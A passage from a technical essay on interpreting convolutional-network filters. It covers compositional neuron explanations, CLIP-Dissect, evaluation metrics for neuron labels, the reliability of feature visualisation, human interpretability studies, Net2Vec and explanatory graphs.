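Mu and Andreas tested this on the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With single concepts, the average IoU was 0.059. This is above the usual cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with the critique's claim that only a small fraction of ResNet filters pass, although the networks and concept lists were different. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average rose to 0.099. One filter's single label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05 and was clearly too narrow. The filter's ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded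 football fields.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a longer formula can always include the best shorter one. With ten concepts, every filter had its own name, while only 42% of the single-concept names belonged to just one filter. This may be a sign that filters are specialised, as Mu and Andreas believe, but long formulas can easily differ in a few incidental terms.

They also read the formulas of 128 filters and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful formulas, 50 combined related words, such as names of towers, and 10 narrowed down a concept, as in the formula for water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 combined things that shared a visible feature the words did not express.

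### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. Suppose a filter marks pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Concept A covers pixels 1, 2, 3 and 5, concept B covers 1 and 2, and concept C covers 3 and 4. A has the highest IoU, 3/5, against 2/4 for each of the others. A search that keeps only the best candidate continues from A, and the best formula it can reach is "A OR C", with an IoU of 4/5. It misses "B OR C", which matches the filter perfectly, because it discarded both B and C as starting points. Keeping ten candidates makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

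*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes a search that can't make this mistake. The search treats pixels with exactly one label separately from pixels with several. For single-label pixels, it can calculate the effect of each connective exactly, because joining two concepts with OR keeps all of these pixels and joining them with AND removes all of them. For pixels with several labels, it calculates the largest and smallest possible overlap. These figures give an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that any extension of an unfinished formula could reach. If the upper limit for one formula is below the lower limit for another, the search can safely drop the first.

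The guarantee covers formulas that use each concept at most once, add concepts one at a time, and never mark a pixel that none of the concepts covers. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per filter, roughly as long as Mu and Andreas's original beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin then checked how often beam search had missed the best formula:

| Network | Filters with a formula other than the best one | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
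|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages cover only the filters for which the two searches gave different formulas. The improvements are tiny, so poor searching was not the main reason for the low scores. Even the best possible formulas for these DenseNet filters have an average IoU of about 0.04, so the vocabulary, the scoring or the filters must be limiting the scores.

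A change in a filter's formula can matter more than the change in its score. One filter went from "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, to "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Only the second formula includes steel sinks. The meaning can also change when the score doesn't. Beam search described one filter as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so this was never tested. The new search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the data equally well without suggesting this.

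Even the best formula usually describes only the strongest activations, so a name based on the top 0.5% doesn't describe the rest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by calculating the IoU for activations between a lower and an upper threshold. A filter can then have one formula for its strong responses and others for its weaker ones.

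### Matching a filter to text

Network Dissection and the formula method both need images with outlined concepts, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and outlining them is slow and expensive. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on many images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the image and the text belong together.

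The method first uses CLIP to score every probe image against every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then averages the filter's feature map over all positions to get one activation per image, and picks the word whose scores best match those activations.

How it does the matching is important. The method uses only the 100 images with the highest average activation, and gives each word t this score:

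score(t) = log p(t | top images) − log p(t)

The first term is high if CLIP gives a high probability that the word describes all the top images. The second is high if the word also suits the top images of many other filters in the layer, so subtracting it penalises general words. Suppose there are three top images, and CLIP gives each a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "poodle". The products are 0.125 and 0.064, which favours "dog". But if the average over all filters is 0.05 for "dog" and 0.005 for "poodle", the ratios are 2.5 and 12.8, so "poodle" scores higher.

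Oikarinen and Weng tested several ways of matching names to the final outputs of a ResNet-50, where the correct names are the class names. Their score picked the right name out of a thousand for 95% of the outputs, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity, which uses all the images. Ignoring weak activations helped here, but training had pushed each of these outputs to be high for one class and low for the rest. The weaker responses of a filter inside the network may be part of what it does. On a random sample of 500 units, people judged the names a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

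CLIP-Dissect can also assign the name of a concept that appears in none of the probe images. With CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset, which contains no birds, it found the correct species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, apparently because CLIP scored those pictures as slightly more heron-like than the rest. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept absent from the images has an IoU of zero. When a filter's real function is unknown, however, CLIP-Dissect may propose "heron" without testing the filter on any pictures of herons.

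The method also loses where in the image the filter responded, because it averages over positions. Single words are too simple to describe some filters, and Oikarinen and Weng say the method sometimes gives a more abstract concept than the filter warrants. They compare their method with MILAN, which writes longer descriptions. Its developers trained it on phrases that people had written about the top images of other filters. Oikarinen and Weng found that its descriptions were often too general, such as "vehicles" for a filter that responds to buses.

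### When no word fits

If every available name scores badly, the filter may not detect one clear pattern, or the list may lack the right name. The edge filter from the first section clearly detects vertical edges, but Broden has no concept called "vertical edge", so Network Dissection would either leave the filter unnamed or give it the name of the closest texture.

People described one AlexNet filter as responding to horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted Network Dissection's label for only 37% of the filters that people had been able to name. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the Broden dataset having few simple colours and textures.

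In one example from Mu and Andreas, the images that activated a filter all contained vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search listed objects that have them, and the filter's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Someone who read only the formula would probably call the filter polysemantic, because the three objects seem unrelated. The formula also wouldn't predict a response to other objects with vertical rails.

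A larger vocabulary solves part of the problem. When Oikarinen and Weng increased their list from 3,000 words to 20,000, the names for the final outputs came closer to the true class names. But the researcher still chooses the list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports scores under two sets of labels, one with 459 concepts, for networks trained on the same scene collection. The best formula for the same filter can change with the set of labels.

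Even people cannot name some filters. In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, 62 of the 256 filters had no accepted description. They might respond to unrelated things, to a pattern that has no word, or to something useful only in combination with other filters. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that the network doesn't represent a concept. An unnamed filter can't support a claim about what it remembers, but the missing name is no reason to think it learned less than the other filters.

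## Checking whether the name is correct

A naming procedure gives a filter whichever name scores best, and that name can still be wrong if the alternatives are worse. The second condition of a memory claim is that the named concept is present wherever the filter responds strongly. Taken literally, this is too easy to meet, since the name "object" would fit almost any filter in a network trained on photographs of objects. A correct name should let someone predict which images activate the filter and which do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a good explanation in much this way and tests whether the scores researchers use to judge names can pick out a correct one.

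### The pets example

Their simplest case has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary filter is active on the two dogs and the cat and silent on the rest, so its correct name is "pet". Here is how four names score:

| Name | Share of activating images that contain the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the filter | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
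| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "dog", two of the three activating images show a dog, which gives 0.67. Both dog images activate the filter, which gives 1. The IoU is also 0.67, because two of the three images that show a dog or activate the filter do both.

Only the IoU is highest for "pet" alone. The first column doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat".

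Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column "recall" and the second "precision", which many readers will find backwards. If you treat the filter as a detector, the first column is its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the name as the prediction and the filter's activation as the truth, which swaps the two terms.

The IoU is a less reliable guide when the correct name is missing from the list. Without "pet", the best name in the table is "dog". If the second dog were a cat, "dog" would drop to 0.33 and "cat" would have the highest IoU, 0.67, even though the filter had not changed. The wrong name that scores highest therefore depends partly on the mix of images in the probe dataset.

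### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. Both start with a concept that matches a unit well and a label for every image that contains it. The missing-labels test deletes half of these labels at random, which makes the concept too specific. The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until their number doubles, which makes the concept too general. A usable score should fall by more than 0.001 in both tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

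They applied the tests to 18 scores, using units from vision and language networks as well as simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of the units in every version of the tests. Five did. The table gives the results on real units for these five and for four that failed:

| Score | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when the labels double |
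|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of units | 99.9% of units |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| "Recall" | 98.7% | 0% |
| "Precision" | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half the images chosen for strong activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation compares activations and labels over all the images, and cosine similarity does the same without first subtracting the averages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision and recall trade off as the threshold changes.

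Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a name is correct because most concepts are rare. Suppose a filter is active on 5 of 10,000 images. A name that fits exactly those 5 has an accuracy of 100% and an IoU of 1. A name that also fits 5 other images is wrong about half of the images it covers, but its accuracy is still 99.95%, while its IoU drops to 0.5.

The 0% for "recall" follows from its definition. Adding labels can't lower the share of activating images that contain the concept, so a more general name never scores worse.

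This is a problem for the very common check of showing people the images that activate a filter most strongly and asking whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the human ratings of both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect as close variants of "recall". (Two of them developed CLIP-Dissect, so they are criticising their own earlier evaluation.) If the top images all show dogs on grass, raters have no reason to reject "dog", "animal" or "grass". They may mark down "animal" for being vague, but they can't discover that the filter outputs zero for horses, because they never see a horse.

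Adding some random images doesn't solve the problem. The last row of the table comes from samples of 50 images, with 25 from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset and fails both on these samples, because the strongest images are still heavily overrepresented.

Another way to check a name is to have a second network generate images of the concept and measure whether they activate the filter. This method favours names that are too specific. If a filter that responds to pets in general is named "dog", generated pictures of dogs would all activate it, and the name would seem correct because the check would never include a cat.

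Random extra labels may seem artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They also measured how well each score ranks correct names above incorrect ones for units with known functions, such as a classifier's final outputs. Correlation did best, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. IoU and F1 reached 0.81 and "recall" 0.67. But "precision", which had failed the missing-labels test, reached 0.80, so a score that fails a test isn't always much worse in practice.

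Passing this test is a minimum requirement, and the test only compares names with each other. IoU passes, which supports using it to choose the best name on a list but doesn't support the cut-off of 0.04.

### Different filters can have the same picture

A synthesised image may seem like better evidence than a word, because no vocabulary limits it and the calculation uses the filter's own weights. But two filters that behave differently can produce the same image. Compare the vertical-edge filter, which has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row, with this one:

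```
-0.1   0   0.1
-2.8   0   2.8
-0.1   0   0.1
```

If activation maximisation runs for long enough, it gives both filters the same picture, black on the left and white on the right. Both filters output 3 for it. For a black patch with a single white pixel halfway down the right-hand column, the edge filter outputs 1 and the second filter outputs 2.8. The second filter responds almost entirely to the middle row, but its picture doesn't show this.

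Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if this can happen, and they showed how far someone could exploit it in a trained network. They used Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Suppose one of its final outputs, F, responds to feathers and another, D, to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Three more units then combine these signals, roughly as follows, where k is a large constant:

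B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 2. E is 1, so B is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0, C is 8, and the new output A is 8, the same as F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though in photographs A responds only to feathers.

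A small change to the circuit could make the picture show anything, including the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every output this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually produce much stronger activations than any photograph, so the researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that output zero until an activation exceeds the range that natural images produce. The synthesised images for all 512 filters in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

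### Does this happen without tampering?

Few people have a reason to alter a network like this, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that such an attack may rarely be plausible, so they also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They argue that if a synthesised picture for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate similar units to those that photographs of cats activate throughout the network.

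They measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised pictures scored around 0, meaning that the activations for a synthesised cat were about as close to those for a real cat as an airplane's were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

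This result is serious, but it covers only the final outputs, which the researchers chose because their correct names are known. We should also expect some difference in early layers, since a synthesised picture can have odd colours and textures and still show recognisable cat features. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but they expected a match in the middle layers, where filters are supposed to respond to object parts, and did not find one.

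Suppose you know only the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. You could guess that any other image's activation is halfway between them, and you would be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. Such a guarantee is impossible even for a simple weighted sum of several inputs, as the two edge filters illustrate.

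However, a proof about guarantees concerns the worst case, and pictures that can mislead may still help most of the time. Geirhos and colleagues quote the method's developers, Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and who later recommended using it together with images from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful for exploring what a filter might detect, but not for confirming it.

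### Can people predict what a filter will do?

Researchers can measure how much the pictures help in practice. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the activations of filters inside Inception-V1. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a filter, nine from the opposite end of its range, and two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to pick the new photograph that strongly activates the filter. Guessing would be right half the time.

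Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% of the time with ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs and were more confident. Their accuracy was close to chance without any reference images.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network responds to natural images. A second experiment with 23 people produced the same ranking and showed no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Cherry-picking doesn't seem to be a major problem. Participants did only slightly better on filters selected for being interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

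These results support the claim that filters respond to something people can recognise, even if they can't always name it. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to make participants as accurate as possible, and they warn that people may do worse on photographs with less extreme activations.

### Which part of the image matters

If all the photographs that activate a filter most strongly show a dog's face, the filter could be responding to the whole face or only to the eyes. Supporters of synthesised images argue that these isolate the feature that causes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim by covering part of a photograph.

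In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a filter in Inception-V1. One copy had a square patch where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the filter more strongly. If the filter responds to a dog's eyes, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

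Participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthesised reference images, and between 66% and 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Participants who saw no reference images reached 60%, presumably by guessing that the patch over the most interesting part of the picture mattered more. A rule of always leaving the main object uncovered would have scored 63%.

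Reference images of any kind therefore raised accuracy only about seven points above what people could guess without knowing anything about the filter. The two researchers who took the test themselves did only one to six points better than the online participants. The patches may have made the task harder because they had a fixed size and could not cover a feature exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues also found large differences between filters. People did fairly well on one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but their accuracy was close to chance on many others.

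Covering part of a photograph tests a memory claim more strictly than asking people to choose between two unrelated photographs. The names "dog head" and "dog eye" predict the same answer for most pairs of photographs, but different answers when someone covers the eyes. The experiment suggests that people who look at the images that activate a filter most strongly often can't tell which of the two names is right.

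### Are filters in larger networks easier to interpret?

Larger networks have more filters, so each filter could specialise more and might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for this effect in nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images with text. The researchers applied Borowski and colleagues' task to 767 units, most of them single channels of convolutional networks, and collected more than 130,000 answers online, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

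With photographs as reference images, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. More accurate classifiers weren't easier to interpret either. The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit of scale.

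The task also became much harder with less extreme test photographs. For a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with text, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesised images. It fell further at the 95th percentile. Units that had been easy at the extremes were not reliably easy at these lower percentiles.

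An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 images. If people can't recognise it from the images that activate the unit most, then a name based on those images covers only a small part of what the unit does. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the weaker activations might reflect a separate behaviour from the strongest ones, which would make the harder task unfair. They found no separate peak at the top of the distribution of activations, which makes this less likely, but a smooth distribution could still include several concepts.

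Even the easy version of the task may exaggerate how well people understand a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches).

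The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so participants could work out what the unit does not respond to and eliminate one of the answers. This may be why Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that their participants had found the right image. It also affects which network does better. The ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80% in the original study, but the transformer does better when measured from these new baselines. Most of the accuracy remains after this correction, so participants did learn something from the strongly activating images.

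### Newer networks and a stricter task

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues published results from two tasks they had designed so that there was no wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled classes, and four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without class labels and are then used for many purposes. The units came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Because these units are not convolutional filters, the results apply to filters only indirectly, but they are among the most recent evidence on whether people can understand single units.

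Participants saw a synthesised image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it responds in them. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. A click scored 50 where the feature's response equalled its average over that photograph, and 100 where it peaked. In the other task, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers measured how well each description matched the images and how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

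The larger of the two networks trained with labels scored 86 on the clicking task. The four foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features also matched the images less well and agreed less with each other. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the networks classified or segmented images. With only six networks, however, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

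Networks were easier to interpret when their features responded in small, well-defined regions. This concentration was the best predictor of interpretability, with a correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship. Both results can be true, since one compares averages for whole networks and the other compares units, but six networks are too few to settle the question.

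Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model trained only on images, yet its features had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions. A person's confidence in a name they wrote is poor evidence that it will predict where the feature responds in a new image.

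## Whether one filter holds one concept

The third condition of a memory claim is that the filter covers the concept and little else. A correctly named filter may also respond to other things, and many other filters may help detect the same concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) ask whether a filter encodes a concept fully, so that other filters add nothing, and whether it encodes the concept exclusively, so that it responds to nothing else.

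A simple count suggests that filters and concepts can't usually match one to one. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Conv5, has 256 filters, while the Broden dataset has labels for more than a thousand concepts. If the layer carries information about most of them, some filters must represent several concepts or work in combination. Fong and Vedaldi make a similar argument and also measured how much filters overlap in practice.

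### One filter against the whole layer

Net2Vec tested each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet on two tasks. In segmentation, which covered 682 concepts, the layer's filters had to outline a concept in an image. In classification, which covered 1,189, they only had to show whether the concept was present.

For segmentation with a single filter, Fong and Vedaldi largely followed Network Dissection, including its threshold for strong activations, but they chose the best filter on one set of images and scored it on another.

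For the combination, they gave every filter in the layer a weight and learned these weights from labelled images, separately for each concept. The prediction for one pixel is

M = σ(Σ wₖ · mₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of filter k, and mₖ is 1 if that filter's activation is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5, which happens when the weights of the active filters add up to more than zero.

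Suppose one filter responds to fur, another to dogs' snouts and a third to wool. The fur filter alone would mark both dogs and sheep. Adding the three filters' responses with weights of 1, 2 and −1.5 gives 1 for a furry patch on a dog's back and 3 for a furry snout, so the combination marks both patches. A patch on a sheep that activates the fur and wool filters gets −0.5, so the combination leaves it out.

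Classification works similarly, but uses each filter's average activation over the image and adds a bias. The single filter in this task is the one with the largest absolute weight in the full combination.

This table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on new images:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
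| Conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

On average, combining filters improved segmentation about two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in AlexNets trained without them. It helped even with colours, where one might expect a single filter to be enough.

A single filter beat the learned combination for the other 24.3% of concepts in Conv5, but this doesn't show that each of those concepts belongs to one filter. A single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so the best possible combination fits the training images at least as well as the best filter. Where the combination lost, the learned weights must have been poor or fitted the training images too closely. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, or were objects that covered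 less than 1% of the image on average, which made training unstable. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures in Conv5 had at most 20 training images that contained the concept, and all but one had fewer than 100.

This explanation is convincing, although some of these concepts might still have a very good filter of their own. The table also counts ties in favour of the combination, so it doesn't show that every concept needs several filters.

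Single filters also missed many images completely. The best filter for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many images of dogs, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi then looked at images spread evenly across the remaining scores. For dogs and airplanes, the combination's outlines made sense on most of these images, even low-scoring ones. The single filter's outlines made sense only on high-scoring images, which are the ones people usually look at when they name a filter.

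Filters that do well alone also tend to have large weights in the combination. For about 82% of the concepts in Conv5, a filter's IoU was significantly correlated with its weight, counting negative weights as zero. A "dog filter" may therefore contribute more than most filters to detecting dogs, without being the only filter in the layer that carries information about them.

### How many filters a concept needs

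Fong and Vedaldi repeated the tests in Conv5 with only the highest-weighted filters for each concept, and looked for the point where adding more filters stopped helping. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes needed about 15 filters, and most other kinds of concept needed up to 50.

These numbers are rough. Fong and Vedaldi kept the filters with the largest weights and did not try every group, so a smaller group might do equally well. For materials and parts, segmentation got worse after the peak, even though adding filters can't remove information. They think training became less stable with more weights to learn. If so, the peak at 8 partly reflects the difficulty of training, and with better training, more filters might have helped.

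### How many concepts a filter serves

To test whether each filter serves only one concept, Fong and Vedaldi counted how often different concepts had the same best filter. In the first layer, around 15% of the filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. If the concepts had been spread evenly, each filter would have been the best choice for about 11 concepts in segmentation and 19 in classification. Many filters in most layers were not the best choice for any concept.

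But this count exaggerates how much filters share, because every concept has a best filter even if no filter in the layer detects it well. With 682 concepts and at most 256 filters, some concepts must also have the same best filter. A first-layer filter that is best for 20 kinds of object probably detects a colour or an edge they have in common.

The learned weights provide better evidence. Fong and Vedaldi compared them across concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two concepts use the same filters in the same proportions. In segmentation, "dog" had a similarity of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse", so the combinations that outline these animals rely on many of the same filters. In classification, the closest concepts to "dog" were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Muzzles and paws don't look like whole dogs, but they appear in the same photographs, and classification doesn't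 require distinguishing them.

### Sheep, horses and cows

Filter 66 in AlexNet's Conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Broden labels each animal separately, so by its labels the filter responds to three concepts and isn't exclusive to any of them. But the filter could be responding to a single concept that Broden doesn't label, such as "torso of a grazing animal".

La Rosa and Gilpin use "((Cat OR Car) AND White)" to illustrate how a logical formula can name a filter. A formula for filter 66 might be "sheep OR horse OR cow". Both formulas list alternatives, but their form doesn't show that sheep and cows have more in common than cats and cars.

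One way to tell the two cases apart is to check what each description predicts. If filter 66 detects the torsos of grazing animals, it should also respond to the torsos of goats and donkeys, and much less to a sheep's head. If it doesn't, that description is wrong. The description "cat or car" gives us no reason to expect a response to any third kind of object. If filter 66 passed this test, it would be reasonable to call it a filter for one concept, even though the concept has no everyday name.

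Fong and Vedaldi say that the concepts that activate a filter are often related by a hidden concept, which people may or may not be able to interpret. But if any uninterpretable concept is allowed, then whatever activates a filter counts as its single concept, and no filter could be polysemantic. A shared concept explains a filter's responses only if it also predicts responses to images other than those used to find it.

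### Separating the parts within a filter

A filter may also respond to several parts of the same object. Zhang and colleagues asked how many patterns each filter has memorised, and developed a way to separate these parts without labels for them. Their method produces an explanatory graph, in which each node represents one pattern in one filter and lines connect the node to related patterns in the layer above.

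When VGG-16 processes a photograph of a horse, a deep filter's feature map may have several peaks, perhaps one on the head, one on the neck and one on a fence in the background. The method has to find the peaks that mark the same part in different photographs and ignore the rest. It assumes that if a peak marks a real part of the horse, filters in the layer above will respond to neighbouring parts, at roughly the same distance and direction from it in each photograph.

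For example, suppose a pattern in the layer above is at position (50, 30) in one photograph and (80, 40) in another. The filter has peaks at (60, 50) and (20, 70) in the first photograph, and at (90, 60) and (70, 10) in the second. The first peak in each photograph is 10 to the right of the pattern and 20 below it, so these two peaks probably mark the same part. The other two peaks are at different offsets from the pattern and may be noise.

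Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to all of a filter's activations with a mixture model, which treats each activation as coming from one of several sources. The sources are the filter's patterns, plus one for noise. Strong activations count for more than weak ones. The model calculates how likely pattern V is to produce an activation at position p:

P(p | V) ∝ ∏ N(p; p′ + d, σ²)^(1/M)

The product covers the M patterns connected to V in the layer above (M is 15 in the experiments). For each pattern, p′ is its position in the current image and d is the usual displacement from it to V. N is a normal distribution, so the probability is highest at the expected position, p′ + d, and falls with distance from it.

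The program starts with random expected positions. It calculates which patterns best explain which activations, adjusts the positions and connections to fit them better, and repeats this 20 times. It works from the top layer down because it uses the upper patterns to identify the lower ones. The top layer has nothing above it, so the program uses only the position in the image for that layer.

To test the patterns on photographs of birds, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each pattern to the bird's head, back and tail. If a pattern always marks the same part, these distances should vary little between photographs. For VGG-16, the average variation was 0.064 of the image's diagonal, compared with 0.140 for the highest peaks of ordinary filters. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is about 20 pixels instead of 44. For ResNet-50, the variation was 0.085, compared with 0.133 for ordinary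 filters.

The method favours patterns with stable positions, so we should expect some improvement on this measure. But the result isn't merely circular, because the method never used the labels for heads, backs and tails. The patterns were also useful for a separate task, locating birds' heads. With only three labelled examples of a head, a system built on the patterns had an average error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best other method in the main comparison.

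The explanatory graph does not measure how many patterns a filter has memorised, because Zhang and colleagues chose the number in advance. In VGG-16, they looked for 40 patterns per filter in two layers and 20 in two higher ones. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, changes the question from how many patterns a filter has memorised to how many can "activate" it. The new wording better describes what the method is used to study.

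They also built each graph from cropped images of a single kind of animal, so the method could separate a horse's head from its neck but could not have revealed that the same filter also responds to cars.

### Training filters to detect one part

Researchers can also change the training so that each filter is more likely to detect only one part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, did this by adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The usual loss measures classification errors. The added term is lower when a filter responds to one part of one category of object and to nothing else:

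Loss = −MI(X; Ω)

X stands for the filter's feature maps, and Ω for the part's possible positions plus the possibility that it is absent. MI is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from the other. It is high if the feature map clearly shows where the part is or that it is absent.

Nobody labels the parts, so the program treats the filter's highest activation as the part's position. It then compares the feature map with a template that is positive near this position and negative further away, so activations near the peak reduce the loss and activations elsewhere increase it. The program also assigns each filter the category whose images activate it most on average. For images from other categories, the whole template is negative, so any activation increases the loss.

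A separate step, the mask, removes activations far from the peak before the next layer receives the feature map. In a 14 by 14 map, it keeps only activations within about three steps of the peak.

In networks trained to recognise one kind of animal, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each filter's strong activations overlapped with the part it matched best, counting an overlap only when the IoU in the image was above 0.2. The average rose from 49.5% to 77.0% for VGG-16, and from 34.8% to 65.4% for AlexNet.

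Some of the benefit comes from the mask. Adding the mask to VGG-16 without the new loss reduced the variation in a filter's position from 0.139 to 0.094 of the image's diagonal. Adding the loss as well gave 0.096, so the loss didn't improve this measure, but it did make the activations more concentrated. Before masking, 57% of the total activation was near the peak in the VGG-16 trained with both the mask and the loss, compared with 37% in the VGG-16 with only the mask.

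The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the networks had to recognise a single kind of animal, the ordinary ones were more accurate. When they had to distinguish six kinds, the new networks did better:

| Network | Ordinary | With mask and new loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 78.2% | 86.1% |

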